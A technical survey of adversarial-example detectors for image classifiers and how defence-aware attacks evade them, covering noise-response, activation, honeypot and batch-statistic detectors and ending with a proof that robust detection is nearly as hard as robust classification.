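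A noise-response detector draws fresh noise for every image, so an attacker can't know the exact signal in advance. But the detector has to give fairly stable answers, or it would accept an ordinary image on one run and flag it on the next. Designers therefore average the signal over many draws, and the attacker can target the same average.

Suppose the signal from a single draw has a standard deviation of 3.2. The average of 256 independent draws then has a standard deviation of 0.2. If the threshold is 3 and the attacker finds an image whose expected signal is 2, the detector will flag the image only if this average is at least five standard deviations too high. The attacker therefore does not need to predict any individual draw.

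Gradients work on averages too. If sᵣ(x) is the signal under random draw r, then for the smooth functions in question

gradient of the average of sᵣ(x) = average of the gradients of sᵣ(x)

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) attacks classifiers that randomly transform their input. The attacker samples several random transformations, computes the gradient for each and averages the gradients. The defence-aware attack of Roth and colleagues used the same kind of average.

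Randomness can still make the search harder, because an average over a few draws is only an estimate. *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses* (2022) studied classifiers that apply random image transformations and treated the variation between gradient estimates as a central problem for the attacker. An attack designed to handle this variation left even a carefully tuned defence with almost no robustness.

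Carlini and Wagner had a similar experience with the dropout detector of Feinman and colleagues. Their first attack tried to minimize the detector's variance directly, but the detector still caught 60% of the attempts. They then looked for images that many copies of the network, each with a different fixed set of units switched off, would put in the same wrong class. An image that fools enough copies will probably fool the next random one too, so the predictions will vary little. This second attack succeeded 98% of the time.

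### Raising the cost and preventing evasion

Adding a detector can't make the attacker's task easier. Every image that fools both the classifier and the detector also fools the classifier alone, so the detector can only rule images out. But an extra signal doesn't necessarily help the defender.

A detector stops an attack only if it catches every change within the attacker's budget (the largest change they can make) that would fool the classifier. Let d₀ be the smallest change that fools the classifier, and d₁ the smallest that also evades the detector. An attack with a budget below d₀ fails even without a detector, and one with a budget between d₀ and d₁ fails because of the detector. With a larger budget, the attacker has to make a bigger change or search for longer, but can still succeed. For Detector A, d₀ is 1 and d₁ is 1.118, so it stops an attacker with a budget of 1.1 but not one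 with a budget of 1.2.

Carlini and Wagner measured this increase for real detectors. On MNIST, the average Euclidean change rose from 2.05 without a detector to 3.81 with the density detector of Feinman and colleagues, and people could begin to notice the changes to the digits. If the attacker has to make changes that people would overlook, this detector comes close to preventing the attack. On CIFAR-10, the dropout detector gave less practical protection even though it increased the necessary change about fivefold, to 1.1, because the altered pictures still looked the same as the originals.

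Combining signals can make a detector harder to evade, but most attacks may still succeed. *A Few Large Shifts* tested a detector with two signals based on inconsistencies between a network's layers. At a 5% false positive rate, the detector withstood about 17% of attacks with either signal alone and 34% with both, so about two-thirds still succeeded against the combination.

For some common signals, the extra condition makes almost no difference at standard budgets. Vashagh and Razavi-Far directly attacked four detectors, based respectively on confidence, energy, the distance of activations from their usual values, and a small classifier trained on activations. The detectors accepted 97% to 100% of the successful adversarial examples. On CIFAR-10 their AUCs were between 0.5% and 3%, so the attacked images were nearly always scored as less suspicious than ordinary ones.

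## What happened when noise-response detectors faced attackers who knew about them?

When Roth and colleagues tested their detector against an attacker who knew what noise it would add, it still caught 71.4% of the attacks on their strongest CIFAR-10 network. By 2020 two other groups had brought the detection rate close to zero on CIFAR-10 with the same perturbation budget. Both used standard search methods and changed only the attack's goal.

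### Two ways to fail the test

Tramèr and colleagues began by splitting the noise statistic into two terms. Let i be the predicted class and j any other class. Without the standardisation, the statistic is

gᵢⱼ(x) = average over η of [ Z(x + η)ⱼ − Z(x + η)ᵢ ] + [ Z(x)ᵢ − Z(x)ⱼ ]

The first term measures instability. It is usually negative, because the predicted class normally stays ahead under noise, and it rises as noise narrows that lead. The second term measures confidence, the lead of the predicted class on the noise-free image. The detector uses only the sum, so an image can fail because noise changes its prediction or because its noise-free lead is unusually large.

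The table continues the invented example from earlier, with a threshold of 3. Each pair of logits gives the predicted class first and class j second.

| Image | Logits without noise | Logits under noise | Instability | Confidence | Statistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 9 and 1 | 8.5 and 1.2 | −7.3 | 8 | 0.7 |
| Standard attack | 12 and 2 | 7 and 6 | −1 | 10 | 9 |
| Smallest successful change | 5.1 and 4.9 | 3.3 and 6.7 | 3.4 | 0.2 | 3.6 |
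| Original defence-aware attack | 20 and 2 | 14 and 4 | −10 | 18 | 8 |
| Attack that imitates ordinary logits | 9 and 1 | 8.4 and 1.3 | −7.1 | 8 | 0.9 |

A standard attack keeps raising the wrong class's score until it runs out of budget, which makes the confidence term abnormally large. An attack that looks for the smallest successful change stops just across the class boundary, where confidence is low but noise easily reverses the prediction.

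Roth and colleagues' defence-aware attack lowered only the instability term. In the table, this attack's prediction is more stable than the ordinary image's, but the detector still flags it because the lead shrinks from 18 to 10.

An attacked image passes only if the model's prediction on it is about as stable and confident as on an ordinary image. The image in the last row meets both conditions, so its statistic is 0.9 and the detector accepts it.

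### Matching an ordinary image's logits

Tramèr and colleagues got such images by copying. They picked an ordinary image xₜ from another class and searched for a small change that would give the attacked image the same logits:

minimise ‖Z(x′) − Z(xₜ)‖² within the budget

With an exact match, the classifier would put the image in the wrong class with ordinary confidence. The attacker therefore doesn't need a separate term for fooling the classifier, or a weight λ to balance the two.

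They ran this attack on CIFAR-10 with the code Roth and colleagues had released. It always fooled the classifier. The detector caught 17% of the attacks when it used one source of noise and 10% when it combined ten. Detection fell because combining ten sources required more lenient thresholds to keep the false positive rate fixed.

Most of the abnormal noise response disappeared even though the goal didn't involve noise, which suggests that much of the response had come with the excess confidence. To remove the rest, Tramèr and colleagues averaged the matching goal over noisy copies of the attacked image. Detection fell to 0%, below the false positive rate, so the detector was more likely to reject an ordinary image than an attack.

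Roth and colleagues had used the same kind of averaging with the standard attack goal, so the improvement came from changing the goal.

Some later detectors adjust the amount of noise to the classifier's confidence. *DNNShield* (2022) describes one that adds more noise when confidence is higher, because ordinary images with low confidence are sensitive to strong noise and would otherwise cause false alarms. This adjustment alone would not expose a matched image with ordinary confidence, because that image would receive an ordinary amount of noise.

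### Imitating the average of a class

In *Are Odds Really Odd?*, Hosseini, Kannan and Poovendran had independently developed a very similar attack and built a stronger detector to try it on. The original test checks only whether noise moves the logits towards some other class. Their detector is a small neural network that takes the ten logits of the noise-free image and the ten average logits of its noisy copies, and is trained to tell attacked images from ordinary ones. They expected it to do better because such a network could reproduce the original test exactly, and it did do better against standard attacks.

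Hosseini and colleagues' logit mimicry attack copies class averages instead of a single image. For each class, the attacker averages the logits of images that the classifier puts in that class, once without noise and once with it. The attacker then alters an image to pull its logits towards both averages for a chosen wrong class.

They tested both detectors on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, using a residual network that classified 92.7% of ordinary test images correctly. The ranges below cover four noise strengths at a 5% false positive rate.

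| Attack | Original test: detected | Learned detector: detected |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 55.4% to 99.9% | 99.0% to 100% |
| Standard goal averaged over noise | 48.8% to 88.2% | 81.6% to 99.6% |
| Logit mimicry | 0% to 2.2% | 0% to 1.6% |

The middle row resembles the defence-aware attack of Roth and colleagues, and most of these attacks also failed. But detection depended heavily on the threshold. At one noise strength, the original test caught 48.8% of the attacks at a 5% false positive rate but only 3.6% at a 1% rate. The detector was close to useless at that noise strength and the 1% rate even before anyone had improved the attack's objective.

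Random flagging at a 5% rate would have caught more mimicry attacks than either detector. This is probably because the attack aims at the middle of a class, so its images look more typical than many real ones.

Hosseini and colleagues also repeated the measurement that had led Roth and colleagues to describe attacked images as lying in a narrow cone surrounded by the true class. They found the cone with images from a standard attack but not with mimicry images, for which, on average, no amount of noise made the true class the most probable one. The cone was therefore a product of the attacks Roth and colleagues had studied, and an attacker can avoid it.

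### Retraining the detector

A defender who knows about the mimicry attack can train a detector on the images it produces. When Hosseini and colleagues did this, the new detector caught 62.7% of mimicry attacks at a 5% false positive rate. The mimicry images therefore still differed from ordinary ones in some way a network could learn, perhaps by being too close to the class average.

Hosseini and colleagues then added the new detector's output to the attack's objective, so that the attack searched for images this detector would classify as ordinary. The detection rate fell from 62.7% to 1.7%, and the attack still fooled the classifier every time.

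Finally, in each of 25 rounds, they attacked the current detector and then trained it further on 1,000 of the new adversarial images and 1,000 ordinary ones. The final detector caught 83.1% of the original mimicry attacks, up from 62.7%, but only 2.9% of new attacks aimed at the final detector itself.

Hosseini and colleagues took this as evidence that no detector can rely on logits, but the margin detector of Zhang and colleagues is a counterexample. The evidence is limited even for learned detectors, because the experiment used only one training scheme, in which a small detector learned from the latest 1,000 attacks in each round. That detector may have swapped one blind spot for another, and a larger one trained on many more attacks might have fewer blind spots.

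The classifier, which stayed the same throughout, probably matters more than the training scheme. The learned detector receives only 20 numbers per image, so more training cannot help if an attacker can match all 20 to those of an ordinary image. A better detector might still work if the classifier prevents such a match within the budget. The 2.9% detection rate after 25 rounds suggests that such matches were easy to find on this classifier. Tramèr and colleagues tested a second network, but with the same image collection and budget.

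### Attackers who could not see inside

The attackers so far had white-box access. *Beware the Black-Box* covers weaker attackers, who had some or all of the training images and, in most tests, could submit images to the defended system and see its answers. They trained a substitute classifier on those answers, created adversarial images that fooled the substitute, and relied on the same images to fool the defended system.

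The study measured how much each defence raised the share of attacks that the system handled correctly, compared with no defence. On CIFAR-10, the test by Roth and colleagues raised that share by 19.3 percentage points on average, and by 31.9 points against one strong attack. Seven of the nine defences in the study never reached a gain of 25 points. Part of the benefit may come from rejecting images, because a rejected image comes back without a class label and the attacker can't use it to train the substitute model.

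On Fashion-MNIST, which contains small greyscale pictures of clothing, the average gain was only 2.32 points. So even when the attacker can't see the parameters, the protection depends heavily on the images and the classifier. These attackers adapted only through the labels they received. They did not try to match ordinary logits on their substitute, so the CIFAR-10 gain could shrink against an attacker who did.

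### The detector that combined noise with effort

Yu and colleagues' detector already addressed excess confidence by combining a noise test with a count of the steps needed to attack the image. They described the two tests as mutually exclusive for an attacker, but did not claim that the detector was impossible to evade.

Tramèr and colleagues found two weaknesses in the original evaluation. First, the attack's goal had four separate terms, which a search was unlikely to satisfy together. Second, the attack's steps depended on the size of the gradient of the usual loss, which can be 100,000 times smaller when a classifier is very confident than when it is undecided. Standard attacks under a maximum-per-pixel budget avoid this problem by using only the sign of the gradient for each pixel. The implementation that Yu and colleagues used kept the gradient's size, so the search could almost stall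 on an image the classifier was confident about.

Two versions of the attack succeeded 8.5% and 32% of the time, which was a clue to the problem because they normally perform within a few percentage points of each other. The detector used the same implementation to count its own steps, so the count was a poor measure of distance from the class boundary. Tramèr and colleagues thought the detector would probably have worked better with standard steps, but left the question open.

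Their own attack avoided the four-term goal. It first made an adversarial image with very high confidence. This image was stable under noise but too far from the boundary, so the attack moved it back along a straight line towards the original. An image very close to the boundary would fail the noise test, but a point in between often passed both tests. If no point did, they started again from a new adversarial image.

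This reduced the classifier's accuracy to 0% on CIFAR-10 and below 1% on ImageNet, with 0% detection on both, using the budgets that Yu and colleagues had chosen. The trade-off they had measured therefore held for the images their search visited, but nearly every photograph had other images within the budget that avoided it.

*Indicators of Attack Failure* (2021) supports the diagnosis about step sizes. It presents automatic checks for attacks that fail because of a poor search and applies them to one component of this detector on 100 images. The component withstood 77% of attempts with the original attack, but only 1% when the attack used standard steps and a longer search. Against a ready-made attack, it withstood 3% or 68% depending on which loss the attack used, so an evaluator who ran only the version that gave 68% would have thought the component fairly strong. These results test the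 evaluation more than the full detector, since Yu and colleagues had already reported that single components were easy to evade.

### Would an adversarially trained classifier help?

Tramèr and colleagues left open how Roth and colleagues' test would perform on an adversarially trained classifier, whose logits are harder to match. Roth and colleagues did not run the test on such networks in their original experiments.

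An adversarially trained classifier would change what the test measures. *Understanding the Logit Distributions of Adversarially-Trained Deep Neural Networks* (2021) reports that these networks have lower maximum logits and smaller gaps between logits than standard ones. Ordinary images would then have a smaller confidence term, and the defender would have to set new thresholds. This could help attackers, because a smaller gap is easier to imitate, but it could also help the defender, because an attack that overshoots the gap should stand out sooner.

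The usual detection rate would also become harder to interpret. *Two Coupled Rejection Metrics Can Tell Adversarial Examples Apart* (2021) points out that adversarially trained models classify more than half of adversarial CIFAR-10 inputs correctly, and argues for rejecting inputs the model would misclassify, whether or not someone has altered them. If 60 of 100 attacks fail to change the prediction, a detector that flags only those 60 has a 60% detection rate but prevents no errors.

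The experiment closest to the one Tramèr and colleagues proposed uses a different signal. The detector in *Attack as Defense* (2021) measures how much effort it takes to attack an incoming image, much like the step count of Yu and colleagues, but it treats easily attacked images as suspicious. An attacker can evade it by raising the model's confidence in the wrong prediction, which usually requires a larger change to the image.

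On a standard classifier, an attacker can raise the confidence of an attack without changing the input too much. On an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 classifier, higher confidence soon required changes that were too large. With changes limited to a Euclidean distance of 1.6 and no detector, low-confidence attacks succeeded 72% of the time, but success fell to 21% and then to 0% as the attacker demanded more confidence. With the detector, no version of the attack succeeded more than 3% of the time, because the detector caught the small changes while the classifier resisted the large ones.

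This is encouraging, but the experiment varied only the attack's confidence. *Attack as Defense* dismisses a direct attack on the effort measurement as infeasible because the measurement has no usable gradient and is slow to compute. Tramèr and colleagues had faced both obstacles when attacking the step count of Yu and colleagues, and overcame them by searching along a line. The 3% figure doesn't show how the combination would fare against such a search.

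He, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Be Your Own Neighborhood*, also report strong results from combining a detector with an adversarially trained classifier. Their detector makes 50 altered copies of an image, for example by rotating it or changing its colours. It uses a second network, whose inner layers were trained on unlabelled images, to check whether the copies get the same label as the original and have similar activations. They claim that an informed attacker's gradients cancel, because changing the labels of all the copies takes a large change to the image, while keeping the activations similar takes a small one.

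Yu and colleagues had made a similar argument for their two tests. Cancelling gradients make it hard for an attacker to pursue both goals at once, but an image that meets both may still exist. The evaluation by He and colleagues is stronger than the original one by Yu and colleagues because it includes the attack of Bryniarski and colleagues, which works on one condition at a time and so avoids adding the two gradients together. It still tests only particular searches, so it cannot show that no image meets both goals.

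## Did detectors based on activations and other statistics hold up better?

Noise-response detectors reduce each image to a few numbers from the end of the network. Even the learned detector that Hosseini and colleagues evaded received only 20. A detector can instead use thousands of activations from the inner layers, and an attacker might find it much harder to make all of those look ordinary at once.

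Carlini and Wagner tested this idea and several others in 2017. They examined the ten detectors proposed in the first seven papers on detecting adversarial examples, and found attacks that evaded all ten.

### Ten detectors from 2017

Three of the ten detectors train a neural network to recognise attacks. Three use principal component analysis, which describes each image as a mixture of fixed patterns, called components, ordered from most to least by how much the training images vary along them. Two apply other statistical tests to images or activations. The last two switch off random units or blur the image, and check whether the prediction changes.

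The changes in the last column are average Euclidean distances, first without the detector and then with it.

| What the detector uses | Unaware attacker | Informed attacker | Change needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra "adversarial" class in the classifier | 98.5% caught (MNIST) | Always succeeded | 2.05 → 2.26 (MNIST) |
| Second network that reads the image | 98% caught (MNIST) | Always succeeded | 2.05 → 2.31 (MNIST) |
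| Second network that reads inner layers | 81% caught, 28% false positives (CIFAR-10) | Succeeded | 0.169 → 0.227 (CIFAR-10) |
| Last principal components of the image | Worked on MNIST, not on CIFAR-10 | Succeeded | No figure |
| First principal components only | No test | Succeeded | Less than for an undefended standard network (MNIST) |
| Principal components of inner layers | 62% caught, 37% false positives (MNIST, first stage) | No test needed | No figure |
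| Comparison of two sets of images | Missed 100 attacks (MNIST) and 10,000 (CIFAR-10) | No test needed | No figure |
| Density in the last hidden layer | Worked on MNIST, not on CIFAR-10 | Succeeded (MNIST) | 2.05 → 3.81 (MNIST) |
| Dropout uncertainty | 75% caught (MNIST), 95% (CIFAR-10) | 98% succeeded | 2.05 → 3.68 (MNIST), about fivefold to 1.1 (CIFAR-10) |
| Blurring | 80% of attacks stopped working | Succeeded | No increase |

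Carlini and Wagner found that five of the ten detectors added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple images. Against an attacker who ignored the detector, six of the ten also did much worse than their designers had reported. Many of the designers had tested with older attacks, while Carlini and Wagner used their own, which searches for the smallest change to the input that fools the classifier.

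The detector based on principal components of inner layers did much worse against the stronger attack than in its designers' tests. They reported that its first stage caught 80% of attacks with no false positives. Against the stronger attack, that stage caught 62% on MNIST and wrongly flagged 37% of ordinary digits. The full detector flags an image if any stage flags it, so its false positive rate was 92% on MNIST and 98% on CIFAR-10.

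Seven of the ten detectors had no public code, so Carlini and Wagner rebuilt them. They found the detector that reads inner layers very hard to train, and its designers might have achieved a detection rate higher than 81%.

### A signal that came from blank borders

The test described earlier that depended on the blank borders of MNIST digits was one of the ten. Its designers, Hendrycks and Gimpel, had noticed that attacked images have larger coefficients than ordinary ones on the last principal components, the patterns along which the training images hardly vary. Carlini and Wagner found the same large difference on MNIST and traced it to the borders.

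Each MNIST digit sits in the centre of a larger blank grid, and the last 74 of the 784 components consist mostly of the border pixels. Together they account for less than 10⁻³⁰ of the variation in the training images. An attack that brightens a border pixel even slightly therefore gives these components values that almost no real digit has.

An attacker can keep the signal the same by building the whole change from the first components. A researcher who tested only on MNIST could easily have mistaken the difference for a property of all adversarial examples.

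A related defence gave the classifier only the first few components. With 25 components, an attacker needed a change nearly three times as large as with all 784. But the original classifier was weak. An undefended convolutional network, the standard design for images, was more accurate and harder to fool than the defended classifier. When Carlini and Wagner added the same defence to a convolutional network, it made no difference to robustness.

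### A second network that reads the inner layers

Metzen and colleagues trained a network to recognise attacks from the classifier's inner activations, so their detector is the closest of the ten to an activation probe. It caught 99% of examples from simple attacks. It caught 81% of those from the stronger attack, but with a false positive rate of 28%, which would already make it hard to use.

To evade it, Carlini and Wagner treated the classifier and the detector as a single classifier with an eleventh class, "adversarial". They gave that class the logit

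G(x)₁₁ = (D(x) + 1) × (highest of the ten ordinary logits)

where D(x) is the detector's score, positive if it flags the image. Suppose the highest ordinary logit is 4. A detector score of 0.5 gives the eleventh class a logit of 6, so "adversarial" wins. A score of −0.5 gives it a logit of 2, and the ordinary class wins. An attack on the combined classifier that ends in a wrong ordinary class has therefore fooled the classifier and evaded the detector together, and existing attacks on classifiers can search for one without modification.

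The average change to a CIFAR-10 picture rose 34%, from 0.169 to 0.227. Although that is a real gain in relative terms, a change of 0.227 spread evenly over the picture's 3,072 values shifts each one by only about one brightness step out of 255, which nobody could see.

Hiding the detector's parameters did not help much either. Carlini and Wagner trained two such detectors on separate halves of the training data and attacked one of them with full knowledge of the classifier. The resulting images evaded the other detector 84% of the time. Allowing a 28% larger change to the images raised this to 98%.

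"Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected" (Carlini and Wagner, 2017) concluded that detectors built from a second neural network were the least effective. An attack that can fool the original classifier can usually fool the detector as well.

### Density in the last hidden layer

Feinman and colleagues' density detector relies on adversarial images having activations in regions where those of ordinary images are sparse. This was true on MNIST, and the detector worked there against an attacker who didn't know about it. On CIFAR-10, Carlini and Wagner compared each test image with its nearest adversarial version and found that the adversarial version had the higher density 80% of the time, even though the attack wasn't designed to raise density. A threshold on low density would have flagged the original images more readily than the adversarial ones.

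On MNIST the attacker had to do something about the detector, and Carlini and Wagner added a penalty to the attack's objective:

max(−log K(x′) − m, 0)

K(x′) is the density at the attacked image, and m is the median of −log K over the training images. The penalty is zero once the attacked image has a higher density than half of the training images. At that point the search stops adjusting the image to evade the detector and can work on fooling the classifier.

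The attack succeeded. It also succeeded, with changes of the same size, when the attacker had only 5% of the training images, none of which the defender had used.

Carlini and Wagner suspect that the detector did better on MNIST because it is in effect a nearest-neighbour classifier, which labels an image by the training images most similar to it. Earlier work had found that a closely related classifier resists attacks on handwritten digits. If they are right, the protection came from how simple the digits are and should not be expected on photographs.

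### Dropout uncertainty

Carlini and Wagner write the dropout signal of Feinman and colleagues, which compares repeated runs of the same image, as

U(x) = average of ‖Fᵣ(x)‖² − ‖average of Fᵣ(x)‖²

Fᵣ(x) is the list of class probabilities on run r. If 29 of 30 runs assign probability 1 to "cat" and one assigns probability 1 to "dog", U is about 0.064. Carlini and Wagner used a threshold of 0.02 on MNIST, so one run that assigned probability 1 to a different class was enough to flag an image.

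Of the ten detectors, this one did best. Unusually, it worked better on CIFAR-10, where it caught 95% of attacks by an attacker who didn't know about it, than on MNIST, where it caught 75%. The first informed attack, described earlier, did badly partly because the signal depends on probabilities, whose gradients vary too much in size for one weighting to work throughout the search. The second informed attack looked for images that fool many copies of the network at once, and it reduced the detection rate to about 2%.

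Even so, the detector made attacks harder. An image that fools many random copies of a network is much like one that transfers to a network the attacker has never seen. On CIFAR-10, such transferable examples needed changes about four times as large as ordinary adversarial examples did, which accounts for most of the fivefold increase. Knowing the network's parameters therefore gave an attacker little advantage against this detector.

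Carlini and Wagner called this the only one of the ten detectors they had not completely broken, and considered randomness the most promising direction for future work.

### Four later detectors and a better search

By 2021 designers knew that they had to test against informed attackers, and several reported that their detectors withstood such attacks. Bryniarski and colleagues attacked four of these detectors again, including the one discussed earlier that compares the classifier with a second network. The table gives the attacker's success rate when each colour value could change by at most 0.01 of the full range.

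| Detector | Designers' figure | New attack, 5% false positives | New attack, 50% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypot | 2% | 100% | 93% |
| Classifier on late-layer activations | At most 13% | 83% | 44% |
| Comparison with a second network | At most 9% | 93% | 77% |
| Statistics of neighbouring pixels | 3% | 98.8% | 54% |

The 50% false positive column shows an extreme case. At that rate, three of the four detectors stopped fewer attacks than a monitor that rejected half of all images at random, which would stop about half of them. With a perturbation budget of 8/255, the attacker succeeded every time against all four detectors at 5% false positives.

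The honeypot defence is the most interesting of these because its designers created their own signal instead of looking for one. During training they planted "trapdoors" in the classifier, small patterns of pixels that push it towards a particular class. A search for adversarial examples should tend to find these shortcuts first because they are the easiest way to change the prediction. The defender knows the average activations S that a trapdoor produces, and flags any image whose activations e(x) point in nearly the same direction:

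cos(e(x), S) = e(x) · S / (‖e(x)‖ ‖S‖)

The trap worked against attacks that did not try to avoid it. A simple one-step attack cut the classifier's accuracy to 6%, but the detector separated the attacked images from ordinary ones with an AUC of 99.4%. An attacker who includes the cosine in the objective can search for other ways to produce the wrong class, and evidently there were many. The designers tested the new adversarial images on their own system and confirmed that the images evaded it.

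The detector based on neighbouring pixels borrows from steganalysis, the search for messages hidden in images. It counts how often one difference in brightness between adjacent pixels follows another, because an attack disturbs these patterns. Bryniarski and colleagues replaced the detector's final stage with a small neural network, so their result is stronger evidence about the pixel statistics than about the exact published detector. They also found it hard to make an attacked image look more ordinary than the original. The AUC was almost exactly 50%, no better than chance, whereas attacks on other detectors often push it far lower.

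Bryniarski and colleagues attribute the designers' low figures to perturbation waste, the problem described earlier with weighted sums of two goals.

### Imitating a whole distribution

Each of these attacks targeted one detector. Kaya, Zafar and colleagues (2022) designed a more general attack in *Generating Distributional Adversarial Examples to Evade Statistical Detectors*. It searches for adversarial examples whose activations follow the same distribution as ordinary inputs' activations. It works on every layer at once because they found that examples could be indistinguishable from ordinary inputs at one layer and still stand out at another.

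The attack targeted detectors that examine a whole set of inputs together, but it also worked against four detectors of single adversarial examples, two detectors of shifts in a dataset and one detector of inputs unlike the training data. An attacker may therefore not need to know which statistic a detector uses, as long as the detector computes it from the classifier's own activations.

Matching a distribution also avoids a weakness of the logit mimicry attack. A retrained detector could often recognise that attack's images, perhaps because they were too close to a class average. The attack of Kaya and colleagues tries to reproduce the variation among ordinary inputs as well.

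Thousands of activations are harder to imitate than a few logits if an attacker works on one layer at a time, since an image that passes at one layer may fail at the next. But the activations all come from the same image, so an attacker who can calculate gradients can work on all the layers together.

### Detectors from 2025 and 2026

Detector designers now usually publish their own results against informed attackers. *A Few Large Shifts*, first released in May 2025, looks for inconsistencies between a network's layers. Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026), in *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models*, use CLIP's similarity scores between an image and a fixed list of descriptions. *GraphRectify* transfers a detector trained on one classifier's activations to another classifier, and *USAD* tests sets of images instead of single ones.

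| Detector | Attack that ignores the detector | Attack that targets the detector |
|---|---|---|
| *A Few Large Shifts* (CIFAR-10) | AUC 96% to 99.99% | Withstood 21% to 23% of attacks at 5% false positives |
| Response profiles, Vashagh and Razavi-Far (CIFAR-10) | AUC 98.9% | AUC 82.4% |
| *GraphRectify* (average of three image collections) | No figure | AUC 87.7% |
| *USAD* (sets of 10 CIFAR-10 images) | Flagged 100% of sets | Flagged 82% of sets |

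**Layer inconsistency.** *A Few Large Shifts* starts from the idea that an attack begins as a tiny change and must grow as it passes through the network. If it grows mostly at one or two layers, those layers should no longer fit together as they do for ordinary images. The measurements support this for standard attacks. Across 12 combinations of network and image dataset, the change grew beyond its normal range at one or more layers in 87.5% of attacked images, compared with 3.6% of images that had only been cropped, flipped or made noisy.

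The detector never receives the original image for comparison, so it uses small networks trained on ordinary images to try to reconstruct the earlier activations from the last hidden layer. Large errors concentrated in a few layers suggest an attack. As a second signal, the detector measures how much the prediction changes under slight transformations of the image, relative to the change in the inner layers' activations.

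An attacker who ignored the detector and sent the classifier up to 1,000 queries per image succeeded on only 2.4% of images. An attacker who included the detection signal in the objective succeeded on more than three-quarters, with a perturbation budget of 8/255. No single search is best against every detector. Here, the second attacker used a simple weighted sum of two goals, fooling the classifier and evading the detector. This worked better than the more careful search of Bryniarski and colleagues, against which the same detector withstood 34% of attacks.

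In the same experiments, the direction that fooled the classifier partly opposed the direction that lowered the reconstruction signal in 99.8% of the attacked images examined. Most attacks still succeeded despite this strong conflict between gradients, which several designers have argued protects their detectors. Pairing the detector with an adversarially trained classifier helped far more, and the combination withstood about 93% of attacks of the same kind.

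Vashagh and Razavi-Far's detector compares each image with 70 general descriptions of animals, vehicles, food and so on, and summarises the similarities in 43 numbers. A small network uses these numbers to classify the image as ordinary or attacked. The most useful addition to the basic similarities was a measure of how they change when the image is slightly shifted, blurred or altered in contrast, which is related to the noise-response test. In one experiment with a standard attack, adding this measure raised the share of attacks caught from 74% to 88% at a 5% false positive rate.

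The fall in AUC from 98.9% to 82.4% is only a rough comparison, since the two tests may have used different settings. The 82.4% figure may also be too high. In the same test, a simple detector based on how far an image's representation is from the usual values kept an AUC of 74%. When Vashagh and Razavi-Far directly attacked a similar distance signal on an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier, its AUC fell below 1%. The different models may explain part of that gap, but a weak attack on the CLIP detectors would also produce it.

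They also reported only the AUC for the attacks aimed at the detector, and the AUC can be high even when detection is poor at a usable threshold.

An activation signal depends heavily on the network that produces it. In *GraphRectify*, a detector applied to a new classifier without adaptation had an AUC of 30%, well below chance. Adaptation raised the AUC to 87.7%, averaged over four attacks that targeted both the classifier and the detector.

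The detector's AUC was 83.6% against a one-step attack but 91.2% against a 100-step attack, which is suspicious because a longer search should evade a detector at least as well as a single step. The attack gave equal weight to fooling the classifier and evading the detector, so the longer search may have used its extra steps to make the classifier more wrong than necessary. If so, an attack that balanced the two goals better would lower the 87.7% figure.

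Of these recent detectors, *USAD* held up best against an attack aimed at it. It measures how widely the last hidden layer's activations are spread across a batch of incoming images and how each image's activations vary under random noise, then compares both measurements with those from a reference set of ordinary images. The threshold limits false alarms to 5% of ordinary batches.

Carlini and Wagner found that an earlier test of this kind missed a set of 10,000 attacked CIFAR-10 images. *USAD* needed only 10 images to detect a standard attack with a budget of 4/255 every time. An attack on the spread signal alone cut its detection rate from 100% to 19%. When the attack targeted both signals, the two together still caught 82% of batches of 10, 99.8% of batches of 20, and every batch of 30.

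Larger batches help because an attacked image may look ordinary by itself, but a slight deviation shared by all of the attacker's images will show up in a large enough batch. To avoid detection, an attacker has to reproduce the variation of ordinary images across the whole batch, which Kaya and colleagues set out to do.

The attacker can also send fewer attacks. *USAD* flagged only 35% of batches in which 40 of the 50 images were ordinary, even though the attack wasn't designed to evade the detector. The spread signal alone flagged 78% of these batches, but it is the signal that an informed attacker suppressed most easily. A flagged batch doesn't show which images are malicious, and a harmless change in the incoming pictures, such as a new camera, could also cause a flag. The test is therefore better suited to detecting a sustained campaign than to stopping a single malicious image.

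## Is there a proof that detection must fail?

No theorem shows that every detector must fail, and the margin detector of Zhang and colleagues is a counterexample to that claim. Researchers have proved two narrower results. *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2022) shows that a detector that withstands every change of a given size would yield a classifier that withstands changes half as large. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) uses cryptography to show that some language models respond to harmful prompts that no fast external filter can tell from ordinary ones.

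### What a robust detector has to do

A classifier is robust at budget ε on an image x with true class y if it outputs y for every image within distance ε of x. Its robust accuracy is the share of images on which it is robust.

A system with a detector can also decline to answer. Tramèr counts such a system as robust on x if it meets two conditions:

- it accepts x itself and gives it the class y
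- for every image within ε of x, it either answers y or rejects the image

The first condition rules out a system that rejects everything. Robust accuracy with detection is the share of images that meet both conditions. Suppose a system rejects 5 of 100 unaltered images and misclassifies 4 others, and an attacker can get a wrong answer past the detector on 20 of the remaining 91. Its robust accuracy with detection is 71%.

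Detection can't be harder than classification at the same budget, because a robust classifier is already a robust detector that never rejects anything. Tramèr's theorem limits any advantage of detection to a factor of two in the budget, if computing time doesn't matter. Many researchers had assumed that detection was much easier.

### Turning a detector into a classifier

Suppose a system has a robust accuracy with detection of 75% at budget ε. Tramèr uses it to build a classifier with a robust accuracy of at least 75% at ε/2. Given an image z, which an attacker may have altered, the classifier does the following:

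1. It runs the original system on z. If the system accepts z, the classifier returns that answer.
2. If the system rejects z, the classifier searches all images within ε/2 of z for one that the system accepts, and returns the system's answer for that image.
3. If there is no such image, it returns a random class.

Suppose the system is robust at ε on an original image x with label y, and an attacker moves x to some z at most ε/2 away. If the system accepts z, it must answer y, because z is within ε of x.

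If the system rejects z, the search in step 2 must find something, because x is within ε/2 of z and the system accepts x. The search may find some other image w first. By the triangle inequality, the direct distance from x to w is no longer than the route through z:

d(x, w) ≤ d(x, z) + d(z, w) ≤ ε/2 + ε/2 = ε

So w is within ε of x, and the system answers y for every image it accepts within that distance. The classifier therefore returns y whichever image it finds. It is also at least as accurate as the original system on unaltered images, because it copies every answer the system gives.

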